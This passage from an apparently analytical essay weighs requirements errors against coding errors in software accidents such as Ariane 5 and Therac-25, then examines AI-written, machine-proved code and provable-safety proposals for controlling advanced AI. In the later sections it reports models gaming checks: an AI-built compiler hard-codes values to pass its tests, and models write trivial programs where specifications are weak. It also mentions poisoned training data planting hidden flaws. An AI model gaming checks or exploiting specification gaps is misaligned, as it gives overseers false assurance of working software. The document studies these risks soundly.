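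None of the 55 incidents came from a compiler, an operating system, a development tool or the choice of programming language. People who rely on a proof have to trust some of these tools, and this evidence suggests that trusting them is more reasonable than trusting the specification.

### Counting deaths instead of incidents

In 1994 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie published a count of computer-related accidental deaths. According to an outline by the blogger yabrielus (2018), *MacKenzie (1994), “Computer-related accidental death”*, he sorted fatal accidents into three categories: physical causes, software error, and human-computer interaction. The third includes medical, military and aviation accidents, and accidents involving robots and other automated machinery.

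This scheme has no separate category for requirements. An accident in which the crew misunderstands what the automation is doing would fall under human-computer interaction, even if the designers had specified the automation badly. The National Research Council describes several air accidents of roughly this type, which investigators attributed to "mode confusion" because the software did what its designers intended but the pilots expected something else. A safety engineer might say that the specification rested on a false assumption about pilots, as with MCAS. MacKenzie's count can't confirm or refute Leveson's claim, because it doesn't separate these cases from ordinary operator mistakes.

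He does support a more modest version of the claim. He concluded that computer-related deaths seldom result from design faults alone, and he wanted psychologists and specialists in organisations to work on safety alongside computer scientists. He thought discussion of safety-critical computing focused too much on software error. He also acknowledged that his data were inadequate and called for systematic data collection.

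Whether we count deaths or incidents can change the answer, as Prokop's list shows. It gives 403 deaths in seven incidents. The two in which extra code could have helped, the 737 MAX and the crash of a Tupolev airliner in 2012, account for 351 of the deaths, or 87%. Programming errors account for 33, or 8%. Which kind of error appears more deadly depends on one aircraft type, because 346 people died on the 737 MAX. Without it, 57 deaths remain, of which programming errors account for 58% and the Tupolev crash for 9%. A count of incidents is less sensitive to a single disaster, though it gives a delayed launch the same weight as a crash.

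### The counts compared

| Study | Unit | Share for requirements | Share for implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | 34 control-system incidents, by primary cause | 44% ("inadequate specification") | 15% ("design and implementation") |
| Lutz, in Colyer's summary | 209 safety-related errors found in testing | No single share; misunderstood requirements are the main human cause of most kinds of fault | About half are behavioural faults, but many of these trace back to requirements |
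| Prokop | 55 incidents, mostly aerospace | 40% (adding code could have averted them) | 18% (programming errors) |
| MacKenzie, in yabrielus's outline | Deaths in computer-related accidents | No such category | Not separated from other software errors |

Requirements errors are the largest group in HSE's count, but not a majority. The same is true of Prokop's count if missing code indicates missing requirements, though she doubts that it does. Requirements errors are most likely to be a majority in Lutz's count, provided that misunderstood requirements and miscommunicated interfaces are counted together, because these are the leading human causes of all four kinds of fault.

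Whether requirements errors cause "most" failures also depends on which other causes are counted. HSE's categories include maintenance and installation, and Prokop's set includes bad data and bad commands. Among the incidents that fall clearly on either the requirements side or the coding side, specification errors outnumber implementation errors by 15 to 5 (75%) in HSE's count, and missing code outnumbers programming errors by 21 to 9 (70%) in Prokop's. Both shares are well below Leveson's "virtually all", partly because she and the NASA teams put cases such as Ariane 5 on opposite sides.

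## The objection that hindsight and classification inflate the count

People can agree on all the facts of an accident and still disagree about whether the requirements were at fault. Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow and Michael Holloway of NASA based an objection on this in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering* (2006). They accept that requirements matter, but argue that hindsight and loose categories lead analysts to find requirements errors almost everywhere.

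### A missing requirement for every accident

After an accident, investigators know what the software did and in what circumstances, so they can write a rule forbidding that behaviour in those circumstances. The project's documents usually lack such a rule because their writers didn't foresee the accident. Analysts then infer, in Johnson and Holloway's paraphrase, that the requirements work must have failed, because the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it.

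But this reasoning works for any accident. Suppose a one-byte counter passes 255, returns to zero and so switches off a safety check. Most programmers would call that a bug, but an analyst can call it a missing requirement, because probably nobody had written that the counter must not return to zero. If every conceivable accident can be blamed on requirements, we learn nothing about real accidents from finding that 90% or 100% of them can be.

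Johnson and Holloway also explain why analysts might be inclined to blame requirements. Requirements work comes early in most projects, so someone who traces causes back in time tends to end there and may mistake the earliest stage for the root cause. They cite Capers Jones, who blamed faulty management and quality control instead. Accident reports contain little about how a company developed its software, and analysts can mistake the missing detail for evidence of poor requirements work. Requirements engineering also has a large research community, whose members have reason to look for causes in their own field.

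Even when a requirement really was missing, better methods might not have supplied it. Johnson and Holloway mention a study by Hansen and Gullesen, who used UML, a notation for software diagrams, to identify faults they had deliberately put into a system with two redundant channels. The study shows that the technique can detect known faults, but not that engineers using it would have found the fault behind a particular accident.

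### Vinter's 24% and Beizer's 8%

The objection about classification rests on two counts of bug reports. Beizer (1990) looked at more than 16,000 reports from major projects funded by the US government and attributed 8% of them to requirements. Vinter (2002) based his study on Beizer's work and classified more than 1,000 reports from seven projects that built embedded real-time systems, which are computers built into equipment and required to respond on time. He attributed 24% of the reports to requirements.

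With samples this large, chance can't explain a gap of 16 percentage points. Johnson and Holloway doubt that the government projects were so much better at requirements. They attribute the gap to the classification schemes, which differed in detail. Vinter used nine broad categories and Beizer used several dozen terms. In their view, investigators who analyse a failure superficially tend to blame requirements, whereas those who analyse it in more detail find technical and organisational causes that are harder to classify.

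This is plausible, but they did not test it by sorting one set of reports under both schemes. The projects were of different kinds, and the two collections may also have started at different stages of development, which would change the mix of errors.

The share of Vinter's bug reports that can be attributed to requirements ranges from about 5% to 49%, depending on what counts as a requirements error. Vinter attributed 24% of the reports to requirements. Of these, 48% involved misunderstandings, typically a disagreement over what a requirement meant. Another 27% involved requirements that had changed, 19% involved missing constraints and 6% involved something else. If only missing constraints count as requirements errors, their share of all the reports is 0.19 × 24%, or about 5%. Vinter also put 25% of the reports under "functionality". If a wrong function counts as a wrong requirement, the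 share rises from 24% to 49%.

Published figures can also change when later sources repeat them. Johnson and Holloway give HSE's share for requirements as 40%, while other accounts of the same booklet give 44%. They also list the remaining causes under different headings.

### The engine controller

Johnson and Holloway's main example is an incident on 4 October 2002, when the fuel flow to a Boeing 717's right engine dropped to zero after takeoff from Launceston, Australia. The engine's electronic controller had found faults in both of its redundant channels and cut the power to a fuel valve, which a spring then closed. The crew landed safely on the other engine.

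The two channels had failed for different reasons. In channel A, the designers had filled unused memory with binary ones, and some had turned into zeros, so the checksum, a total the computer recalculates to detect corrupted memory, no longer matched. In channel B, the solder joints on five resistors had cracked, probably because the resistors and the circuit board expanded by different amounts as they warmed up.

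The memory fault alone could be classified in three ways. It could be a requirements error, because the programmers wrongly assumed that the ones would stay ones. It could be a design error unrelated to the requirements, because choosing the filler is part of detailed design. Or, if an earlier requirement had demanded resistance to flipped bits, it could be the engineers' failure to check the design against a correct requirement.

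An analyst who looked no further than the memory would also have missed the problem with the solder. Both channels used the same type of resistor package, so the same stresses could disable both. Twenty days later the left engine of the same aircraft lost power, and six days after that an engine on an American 717 did too. Inspectors found cracked solder joints in both channels each time. New filler for the memory would probably not have prevented either failure.

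The example shows what a narrow focus on requirements could miss, but nobody seems to have been misled, because the manufacturer reduced the stress on the resistors as well as changing the memory filler and the fault warnings. Johnson and Holloway acknowledge that they studied only one incident in detail, but they consider it typical of a larger class. They say that Ariane 5 failed through a very similar interaction between software requirements and hardware. The Ariane 5 inquiry contradicts that comparison, because it found that the computers had no hardware fault when they shut down.

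### One rocket, several verdicts

The first Ariane 5 broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after its main engine's ignition sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measured its attitude and movement. The two systems had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other was on standby.

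Engineers had taken the software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included an alignment function, which works out the unit's orientation while the rocket stands on the pad and produces nothing meaningful after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for a while so that controllers could resume a countdown halted in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They did so once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the project kept it to keep the two rockets' software the same. As a result, the function ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

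One of its results was the horizontal bias, a number that depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number no longer fitted. The conversion raised an exception, the program's signal that an operation has failed. The specification required the system to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting down the processor.

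The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, and the aerodynamic load tore it apart.

The developers' analysis had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail, and they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that these variables were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but there is no evidence that anyone checked this assumption against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements and specification.

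Peter Ladkin, in a 1998 analysis that Johnson and Holloway quote, calls this a requirements error. The programmers had followed Ariane 4's requirements, which implied a limit on horizontal velocity, but the Ariane 5 specification didn't include that limit. Prokop's NASA teams recorded a programming error and no missing code. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed "specification and design errors" in the unit's software, but SIAM News reported the same findings under the headline *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error*, which mentions only the failed conversion.

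None of them disputes the sequence of events, but they differ over which step to call the cause. The rocket could have survived if engineers had stated a velocity range, protected a conversion, handled exceptions differently or switched off a function that no longer had a purpose.

Ladkin's passage also shows how such counts can become circular. He writes that "it is not surprising that it was a requirements error", because over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems are requirements errors, and for that figure he cites the JPL study that he says "has become folklore". He does have an independent argument from the project's documents. But if analysts let a statistic guide how they classify doubtful cases, and then add those cases to the statistic, each new case will seem to confirm the figure they started with.

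### Therac-25 and the Patriot missile

Two cases are a harder test of Leveson's claim that in no accident did the code break sound requirements. Prokop's teams recorded both, like Ariane 5, as programming errors with no missing code. One is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Leveson investigated the accidents herself, and her 1993 paper with Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describes the faults in detail.

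The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. A turntable had to move a target and a filter into the beam's path, because without them the strong beam could kill the patient.

At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. By then one part of the program had set the beam for X-rays and was adjusting the magnets, which took about eight seconds. It had a check for edits during this period, but it cleared a flag too early, so the check worked only during the first of several short delays. Another part of the program registered the edit and set the turntable for electrons, so the beam came on with settings that did not match the turntable. This happened twice in three weeks, and both patients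 died of their overdoses.

At Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, the fault was in a one-byte counter like the one described earlier. The program checked the turntable's position whenever the counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass through a set-up routine, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at that moment, and the beam came on while the turntable was holding a mirror, used to position patients, where the X-ray target should have been. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The manufacturer, AECL, corrected the fault by having the program store a fixed non-zero value instead of counting.

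In both accidents, the program already had a check for the dangerous condition, but a coding error disabled it. Leveson and Turner call the Therac-25 accidents "fairly unique in having software coding errors involved", which is hard to reconcile with Leveson's later claim of "none".

The other case is a Patriot missile that failed to intercept a Scud in 1991. The Scud hit an American barracks, killing 28 soldiers and injuring 100. Prokop attributes the failure to a 24-bit rounding error that grew as the system ran. Of the incidents in which software produced wrong output instead of stopping, this is the only one the NASA teams thought a reboot would have fixed.

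Counting only accidents may also make the claim look stronger than it is. In a thread called *Correctness by Construction* on a system safety mailing list, someone wrote that wrongly implemented requirements had never caused the loss of an airliner in passenger service. Someone replied that this was true, but that luck and piloting skill had prevented what could well have been three such losses, involving a Malaysian Boeing 777 in 2005 and two Qantas A330s in 2008. Prokop's teams, however, attributed one of the Qantas incidents to missing code, not a programming error.

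### Whether Leveson's reply could be refuted

When others blame a program's logic for an accident, Leveson replies that the flawed logic came from inadequate requirements. A critic could refute this only with an accident in which the code violated correct, complete and safe requirements.

Suppose AECL had written, "The beam must stay off unless the turntable is in the right position for the selected treatment." The code at Yakima would have broken that rule. A defender of the claim could still say the requirements were incomplete because they did not also require hardware to block the beam. Requiring such hardware is good engineering. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same software error as the machine at Tyler, but its separate protective circuits meant that the error blew fuses and hurt nobody. Leveson and Turner conclude that no single software error should be able to cause a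 catastrophe.

But this answer to the critic makes the claim true by definition. If requirements count as complete only when they would have prevented the accident even with faulty code, no accident can happen under complete requirements. Evidence could refute the claim only if someone decided what complete requirements contain before looking at the accident.

### Reading the specification literally

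A stricter rule avoids this problem. An error counts as a requirements error only if the harmful behaviour is consistent with every sentence of the written specification, read literally. Otherwise, it is an implementation error. The specification here is the document the programmers worked from, as it stood before the accident.

The document was written before the accident, so nobody can settle the matter by inventing a requirement afterwards. The rule also separates errors that a machine-checked proof would reveal from those it would not.

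| Case | What the specification contained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | An order to shut down on any exception, and no trajectory data for the new rocket | Requirements error |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | A demand for metric units, which the data did not meet | Implementation error |
| Therac-25 at Tyler and Yakima | Unknown; there may have been hardly any written specification | Undecided, but probably implementation errors |
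| Patriot | Unknown | Undecided |
| Engine controller's memory | Unknown whether it demanded resistance to flipped bits | Undecided |

On Ariane 5, the rule supports Ladkin's classification over that of the NASA teams. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board states that the supplier was "only following the specification given to it" when it made the processor stop. This also limits the hindsight objection, because the requirement that called for the fatal shutdown was already written down and doesn't have to be imagined afterwards. The same is true of the rules that made MCAS push the nose down on the 737 MAX. The Board does not say whether the main computer's own specification allowed it to treat a diagnostic pattern as flight data, so that step in the Ariane failure remains unresolved.

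Formal methods can still help to find a requirements error in this sense. To prove that no conversion on Ariane 4 could fail, engineers would have had to state a limit on the horizontal bias. The limit would have been true for Ariane 4, and the proof would have succeeded, but the Ariane 5 engineers would have inherited a written assumption to compare with their trajectory. The Board similarly recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values it would receive.

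Mars Climate Orbiter is the clearest counterexample to "none". The Therac-25 would be a stronger one if its specification were available. An FDA reviewer noted an "apparent lack of documentation on software specifications", and Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, points out that nobody officially investigated the accidents. If there was no specification, a literal reading permits any behavior, and every failure of undocumented software would count as a requirements error. That would bring back the catch-all category that Johnson and Holloway object to, so it is fairer to call the Therac-25 undecided. The disabled checks are still good evidence of what the programmer meant the code to do.

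How to classify the Patriot failure depends on how long the specification required the system to track accurately without a restart. If it required this for only a limited time and the system had run for longer, the specification permitted the failure. If it set no limit, the rounding error violated the specification.

Under this rule, a requirement as broad as "the system must be safe" would turn every accident into an implementation error, because it forbids them all. The rule should therefore apply only to statements about the software's own inputs and outputs that are precise enough to check a program against. Ambiguous wording is harder to deal with. Nearly half of Vinter's requirements bugs were misunderstandings, often about what a sentence meant, and the verdict on Mars Polar Lander's system requirements depended on the meaning of the word "use". A literal reading can't settle such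 cases, although a formal specification would have forced somebody to choose a meaning.

No one yet knows what share of serious failures would count as requirements errors under this rule. Finding out would require the original specification for each incident, and Johnson and Holloway note that few accident reports discuss the software's development at all.

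## The case for people writing specifications and AI writing code and proofs

Machine-checked proofs could prevent most of the serious failures that begin in the code, however many there are. Few companies use such proofs because they have been so expensive. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) gives the figures for seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers had proved correct by 2009. The proof for its 8,700 lines of C ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years, or about half a day per line of code. He argues that bugs in most software cost less than such a proof would. But language models can now write code and are getting good at writing proofs, so he expects proof to become cheap enough for ordinary software.

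Two years earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had proposed the same division of labour as a way to keep control of AI that is more capable than people. They want software to carry a proof that it complies with its specification, and they divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets it.
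4. Prove that the code meets it.

They would have people do step 2, with AI helping to make sure the specification includes everything people want. AI could do the rest, except write the proof checker. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a person describes a program in plain English and accepts code that may have bugs.

### One task from start to finish

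Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, include a task that is small enough to follow. It asks for a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits. The specification has three conditions:

- **Given:** both input lists contain only zeros and ones.
- **Ensure:** the output list contains only zeros and ones.
- **Ensure:** value(output) = value(first input) + value(second input).

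It also defines the "value" of a list as 0 if the list is empty, and otherwise as the first digit plus twice the value of the remaining list.

The specification doesn't include carrying a one to the next column. The model has to find a method of addition and prove that it works for lists of every length. In the benchmark, a script first looks for cheating, such as a command that makes the checker accept a claim without proof, or a change to the specification. The checker then either accepts the file or returns error messages. If there are errors, the model tries again. Most tasks allow five attempts.

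Proof checkers differ in how much code people have to trust. In the languages Dafny and Verus, the model adds hints to the code, such as a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, the model builds the proof from explicit steps, and a kernel of a few thousand lines checks each one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for another system, Metamath, of only 300 lines. A model may have to search through an enormous number of candidates to find a proof, but checking one is quick, so it doesn't matter how the model found it. Lean (2026) lists independent kernels in several languages, which can expose one another's bugs. The large verifiers behind languages like Verus offer weaker protection because, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) points out, they have bugs that can affect what they accept.

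People can misread even this small specification. Its definition of "value" puts the least significant digit first, the reverse of the usual order. Someone who didn't know this would enter 3 and 1 as 011 and 001. The shortest output that the specification allows is 0101, which that person would read as 5 instead of 4, even though the code had been proved correct.

### The advocates' arguments

One argument is that a specification can be much shorter than the code, and so easier to get right. It takes only a line or two to say that a sorting program must return the same items in increasing order, but a fast sorting algorithm is longer. Where no short description exists, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct. AI would then write a fast version and prove the two equivalent.

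De Moura, whose team develops Lean, reports an experiment in which Claude, a general-purpose model, converted the widely used compression library zlib to Lean with little human guidance. The Lean version passed the library's existing tests, and Claude proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original at every compression level, for inputs under 1 GiB. The theorem takes about three lines to state.

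A statement that short also leaves a lot out. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it too. The theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller, or to be in a format that other programs can read. In the experiment, the evidence on such points came from the tests. Using an existing program as the specification avoids this kind of omission, but it preserves the old program's mistakes. If AI had translated Ariane 4's alignment software and proved the translation equivalent, the translation would still have shut down on Ariane 5.

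Advocates also argue that nobody has to trust the model that wrote the code. Kleppmann points out that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this to hostile AI, which can't prove a falsehood however intelligent it is. De Moura warns that someone who corrupted a model's training data could plant subtle flaws in all the software it wrote, and could design them to pass the tests. He adds that a C compiler built by AI agents at Anthropic already contains fixed values that serve only to satisfy its test suite. This trick would not work against a proof, which covers every input.

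But if we don't trust the programmer, the specification has to be better. A well-meaning programmer who finds a gap will usually do something sensible, while a hostile one can choose the most harmful program the specification permits. Models can exploit gaps without being hostile. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes meet a benchmark's specifications with exponential-time algorithms, because the specifications don't limit running time.

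Advocates can also reply that wrong requirements are a danger under every method, since tested, hand-written code can implement a bad requirement as faithfully as proved code can. If proof removes implementation errors and changes nothing else, the software is safer, by an amount that depends on how many failures begin in the code.

But "everything else as it was" is an assumption. Programmers implementing a rule sometimes notice that it makes no sense, and that chance to catch the mistake is lost if AI writes the code without raising questions. De Moura accepts that the effort of writing code used to force careful design. He expects specifying and proving to do the same, because people attempting a proof have to state their assumptions and will discover that some are wrong when the proof fails. A proof fails when the assumptions are too weak to support the conclusion, but not when an assumption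 is strong and false, like the one about the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors.

Finally, the approach would free people to concentrate on the specification, which would be a good use of their time if Leveson is right about where accidents begin. Kleppmann hopes that engineers will stop reading AI-generated code, just as they no longer read the machine code that a compiler produces. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) offers some early support for this shift. It describes AI agents writing a large collection of security software with proofs in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification. The bottleneck moved from writing the software to specifying it correctly and reviewing it against the published standards. Standard test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications caught defects that the proofs had missed. The paper recommends that standards bodies publish formal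 specifications themselves. This would prevent copying errors but not errors in the standards, and the reviews in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* found some of those too.

### How well models write proved code

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models without special training. Together, the models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The best single model did considerably worse in each language. The tasks were small, with solutions typically under 100 lines.

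In May 2026, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters) tested newer agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems that the 2025 benchmark had also included. The agents produced proved code for up to 92.3% of the sound specifications. The nine models of 2025 had together solved 13 of the 161 problems, or 8.1%.

The earlier models had only five attempts at each problem, and their score was out of a total that included problems with faulty specifications. But the faulty specifications can't explain most of the rise. Even if all 13 solved problems had sound specifications, excluding the faulty ones would raise the 2025 score to only about 16%.

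| Test | What the model wrote | Best single system | At least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, Dafny (2025) | Code and proof | 67.5% | 82% |
| Vericoding, Verus (2025) | Code and proof | 31% | 44% |
| Vericoding, Lean (2025) | Code and proof | 18% | 27% |
| CLEVER problems, Lean (2025) | Code and proof | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| CLEVER, sound specifications only (2026) | Code and proof | up to 92.3% | not given |
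| DafnyBench (2025) | Proof hints for existing code | 89% | 96% |
| DafnyBench (2026) | Proof hints for existing code | 92.7% | not given |

The last row comes from *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), whose system completed 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench. DafnyBench is an easier kind of test because the code already exists and the model only has to help the verifier confirm it. The best score in June 2024 was 68%, so most of the improvement came before 2026. Breen and colleagues also built a harder set of 250 competition problems, and found that proof success and ordinary test results measure different things.

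The audit of CLEVER is also relevant to Leveson's claim. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications arguably wrong, although the benchmark's creators had accepted every one. The best agents failed on fewer than one in twelve of the sound specifications, while people had approved a questionable specification for about half of the problems. A benchmark's creators have less at stake than the engineers of a flight control system, and some of the disputed specifications may reflect a defensible reading of an ambiguous problem. But the problems were short programming exercises, which should be much easier to specify than an aircraft.

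Bursuc and colleagues found a similar problem when they inspected a sample of successful solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. When a weak specification allowed a trivial program, the models sometimes wrote one.

### Leveson's objection and the world model

Leveson objects that proof improves the part of development that had not failed in the accidents she studied. Tegmark and Omohundro praise her book on safety engineering, but their four steps leave all the difficulty of getting the requirements right to step 2.

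A more developed reply is available from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, and their framework has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the safety specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

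Without a world model, they explain, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. With one, it can check outcomes. In Zave and Jackson's notation, the world model is D and the safety specification is R. The verifier has to establish

D, C, P ⊢ R

where P and C are again the program and the computer. One proof now covers every step from the program to the requirement.

That would have helped in some of the accidents. The Mars Polar Lander engineers, for instance, would have had to state their assumption about the leg sensors in D, where somebody could have checked it against the leg tests.

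Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a way to model people. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so the world model can describe a range of possible behaviour, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of it. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly to MCAS. If a world model had included pilots who took much longer, and the false sensor reading that set off MCAS, an attempt to prove the aircraft safe should have failed.

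The guarantee can allow for errors in the model too. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves that the system stays safe for n steps, then in the real world it stays safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 10,000, this is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. But we can't get ε from a proof. Before the Warsaw accident, engineers would probably have thought it very unlikely that an aircraft would be on the runway without enough weight on both main legs.

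Some assumptions can be checked while the system is running. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors that watch for conditions outside the world model and switch to a backup with a simpler safety specification. The revised MCAS does something similar on a small scale by comparing its two angle-of-attack sensors instead of relying on one to be right. Such monitors work only for assumptions that somebody has identified and that the available sensors can test.

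The world model therefore turns some domain assumptions into statements that people can inspect, test or monitor. Any remaining error is now in the world model, and how easy it is to miss depends on how people write the model. If the model is a list of known facts, the proof will fail when a fact it needs is missing. But leaving a danger out of a simulation that defines everything that can happen makes the proof easier. For example, a simulated lander whose sensors respond only to the ground will pass, and the proof will not show that real sensors also respond when the legs unfold. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters for safety, and where feasible to err on the side of including too much, but no verifier can confirm that the model covers every such effect.

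They consider the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". This is a good answer to anyone who claims that testing avoids the problem. It is less effective against Leveson, who doesn't deny that engineers need models. She argues that accidents come from what the models leave out, and engineers can't write down an assumption they don't know they are making. The framework should reduce accidents caused by assumptions that somebody on the project could have corrected, as on the Mars Polar Lander, but it offers less help with dangers that nobody has imagined.

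### What became of the proposal

Dalrymple went on to lead a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its original plan was to use AI to control physical systems, with quantitative safety guarantees. This would have tested the world-model idea on problems like Leveson's.

ARIA has since changed that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, so ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised models. It later turned to cybersecurity and cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems, but let the first-round projects finish. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains to build its models, which gives some idea of the work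 a world model requires.

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks teams to state the threats and assumptions behind each proof. A separate team then attacks the finished system, which may reveal a false assumption in the proof. These projects will provide better evidence than the benchmarks on whether AI can prove large programs correct, but they will provide less evidence on whether anyone can adequately model a power grid or a pilot.

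In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current director, Ammann, writes that as proof becomes easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that help people express what they need and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

People may increasingly approve specifications instead of writing them. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent interviews a person about what the software should do, then produces the specification, code, proof, tests and a simplified restatement of what it has proved. The person's only remaining job is to check that restatement. The verifier can't help with this because, as *claimcheck* (2026) points out, it has access only to the specification, not to the requirement behind it.

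## How the share of requirements errors differs between kinds of software

The counts so far come mostly from machinery, aircraft and spacecraft. Most software controls nothing so dangerous, and the case for AI-written proofs extends to that software too. The National Research Council says requirements errors are by far the largest class of developers' mistakes behind software failures. It puts bugs at 3% in MacKenzie's count of fatal accidents, though that count doesn't separate coding mistakes from other software errors. But the Council calls security an exception to some extent, because the overwhelming majority of reported and exploited vulnerabilities are in the code.

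### Security flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The best-documented kind is the memory-safety error, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, such as the eleventh item of a ten-item list. C and C++ do little to prevent these errors, which sometimes let an attacker take over the program. Microsoft and the developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, have long attributed about 70% of their serious security flaws to memory-safety errors.

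These are implementation errors on almost any definition. No specification requires a program to read past the end of a list, and a checker can rule this out without any description of what the program is for. Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus do so by default, even with no other specification. The National Research Council adds that such errors are common because people chose languages and libraries that allow them, so an analyst could still attribute them to an earlier stage.

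Coding errors probably matter more in security because an attacker chooses the input. Suppose an error appears on one input in a billion. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, and ordinary users may never encounter it. But an attacker who has studied the code can supply that input on the first try.

Google's Android operating system gives some idea of what happens when an automatic check removes one class of implementation error. Google has been writing new parts of Android in Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could violate memory safety. In effect, the code needs a small proof that it meets a fixed specification. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that focusing on new code quickly reduces the risk of the whole system, which suggests that a company could benefit from proofs without first going back over all its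 old programs.

The 70% figure is out of date for Android. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to Google figures relayed by the security firm ThreatDown. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years. The Hacker News (2025) puts a later count at fewer than 50, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

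The other kinds of vulnerability seem to have increased in the meantime. If the 223 memory-safety errors in 2019 were 76% of the total, there were about 70 other vulnerabilities. If the later memory-safety count was close to 50 and the share was 24%, there were about 158 others. The total would then have fallen by only 29%, although memory-safety errors fell by 78%. This estimate combines rounded figures from separate reports, but the others must have increased unless the later memory-safety count was below about 22. Android may have had more code by then, or people looking for flaws may have turned to the kinds that remained. Some of the other vulnerabilities will also be coding errors, such as leaving out a permission check that the design required.

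Vander Stoep also reports that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, while Android's 5 million lines of Rust have had one, or 0.2 per million. Google caught that one before release. A rate based on one case is uncertain, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval would be only about 1.1 per million. Age is a bigger problem for the comparison, because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code.

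His figures on rollbacks, in which developers withdraw a change that has gone wrong, cover more than security. Android's developers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. If the changes differed only in language, about three-quarters of the C++ rollbacks would be due to errors that Rust helps prevent, and few of those would be errors in the requirements. Many of the developers write both languages, but the teams may still use Rust for different kinds of work.

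An older comparison also suggests that coding matters most in security. Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme that concentrates on a product's security features, such as access control. According to the National Research Council, the evaluation cost many millions of dollars and took about three years, yet the product had many vulnerabilities before and after it. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft used threat modelling, which means working out how someone might attack a system, and tools that search code for errors. Windows Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of Windows 2000, even before it was evaluated. Microsoft credited a reduction in coding errors, although threat modelling is partly a way to find missing requirements.

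### Outages and everyday failures

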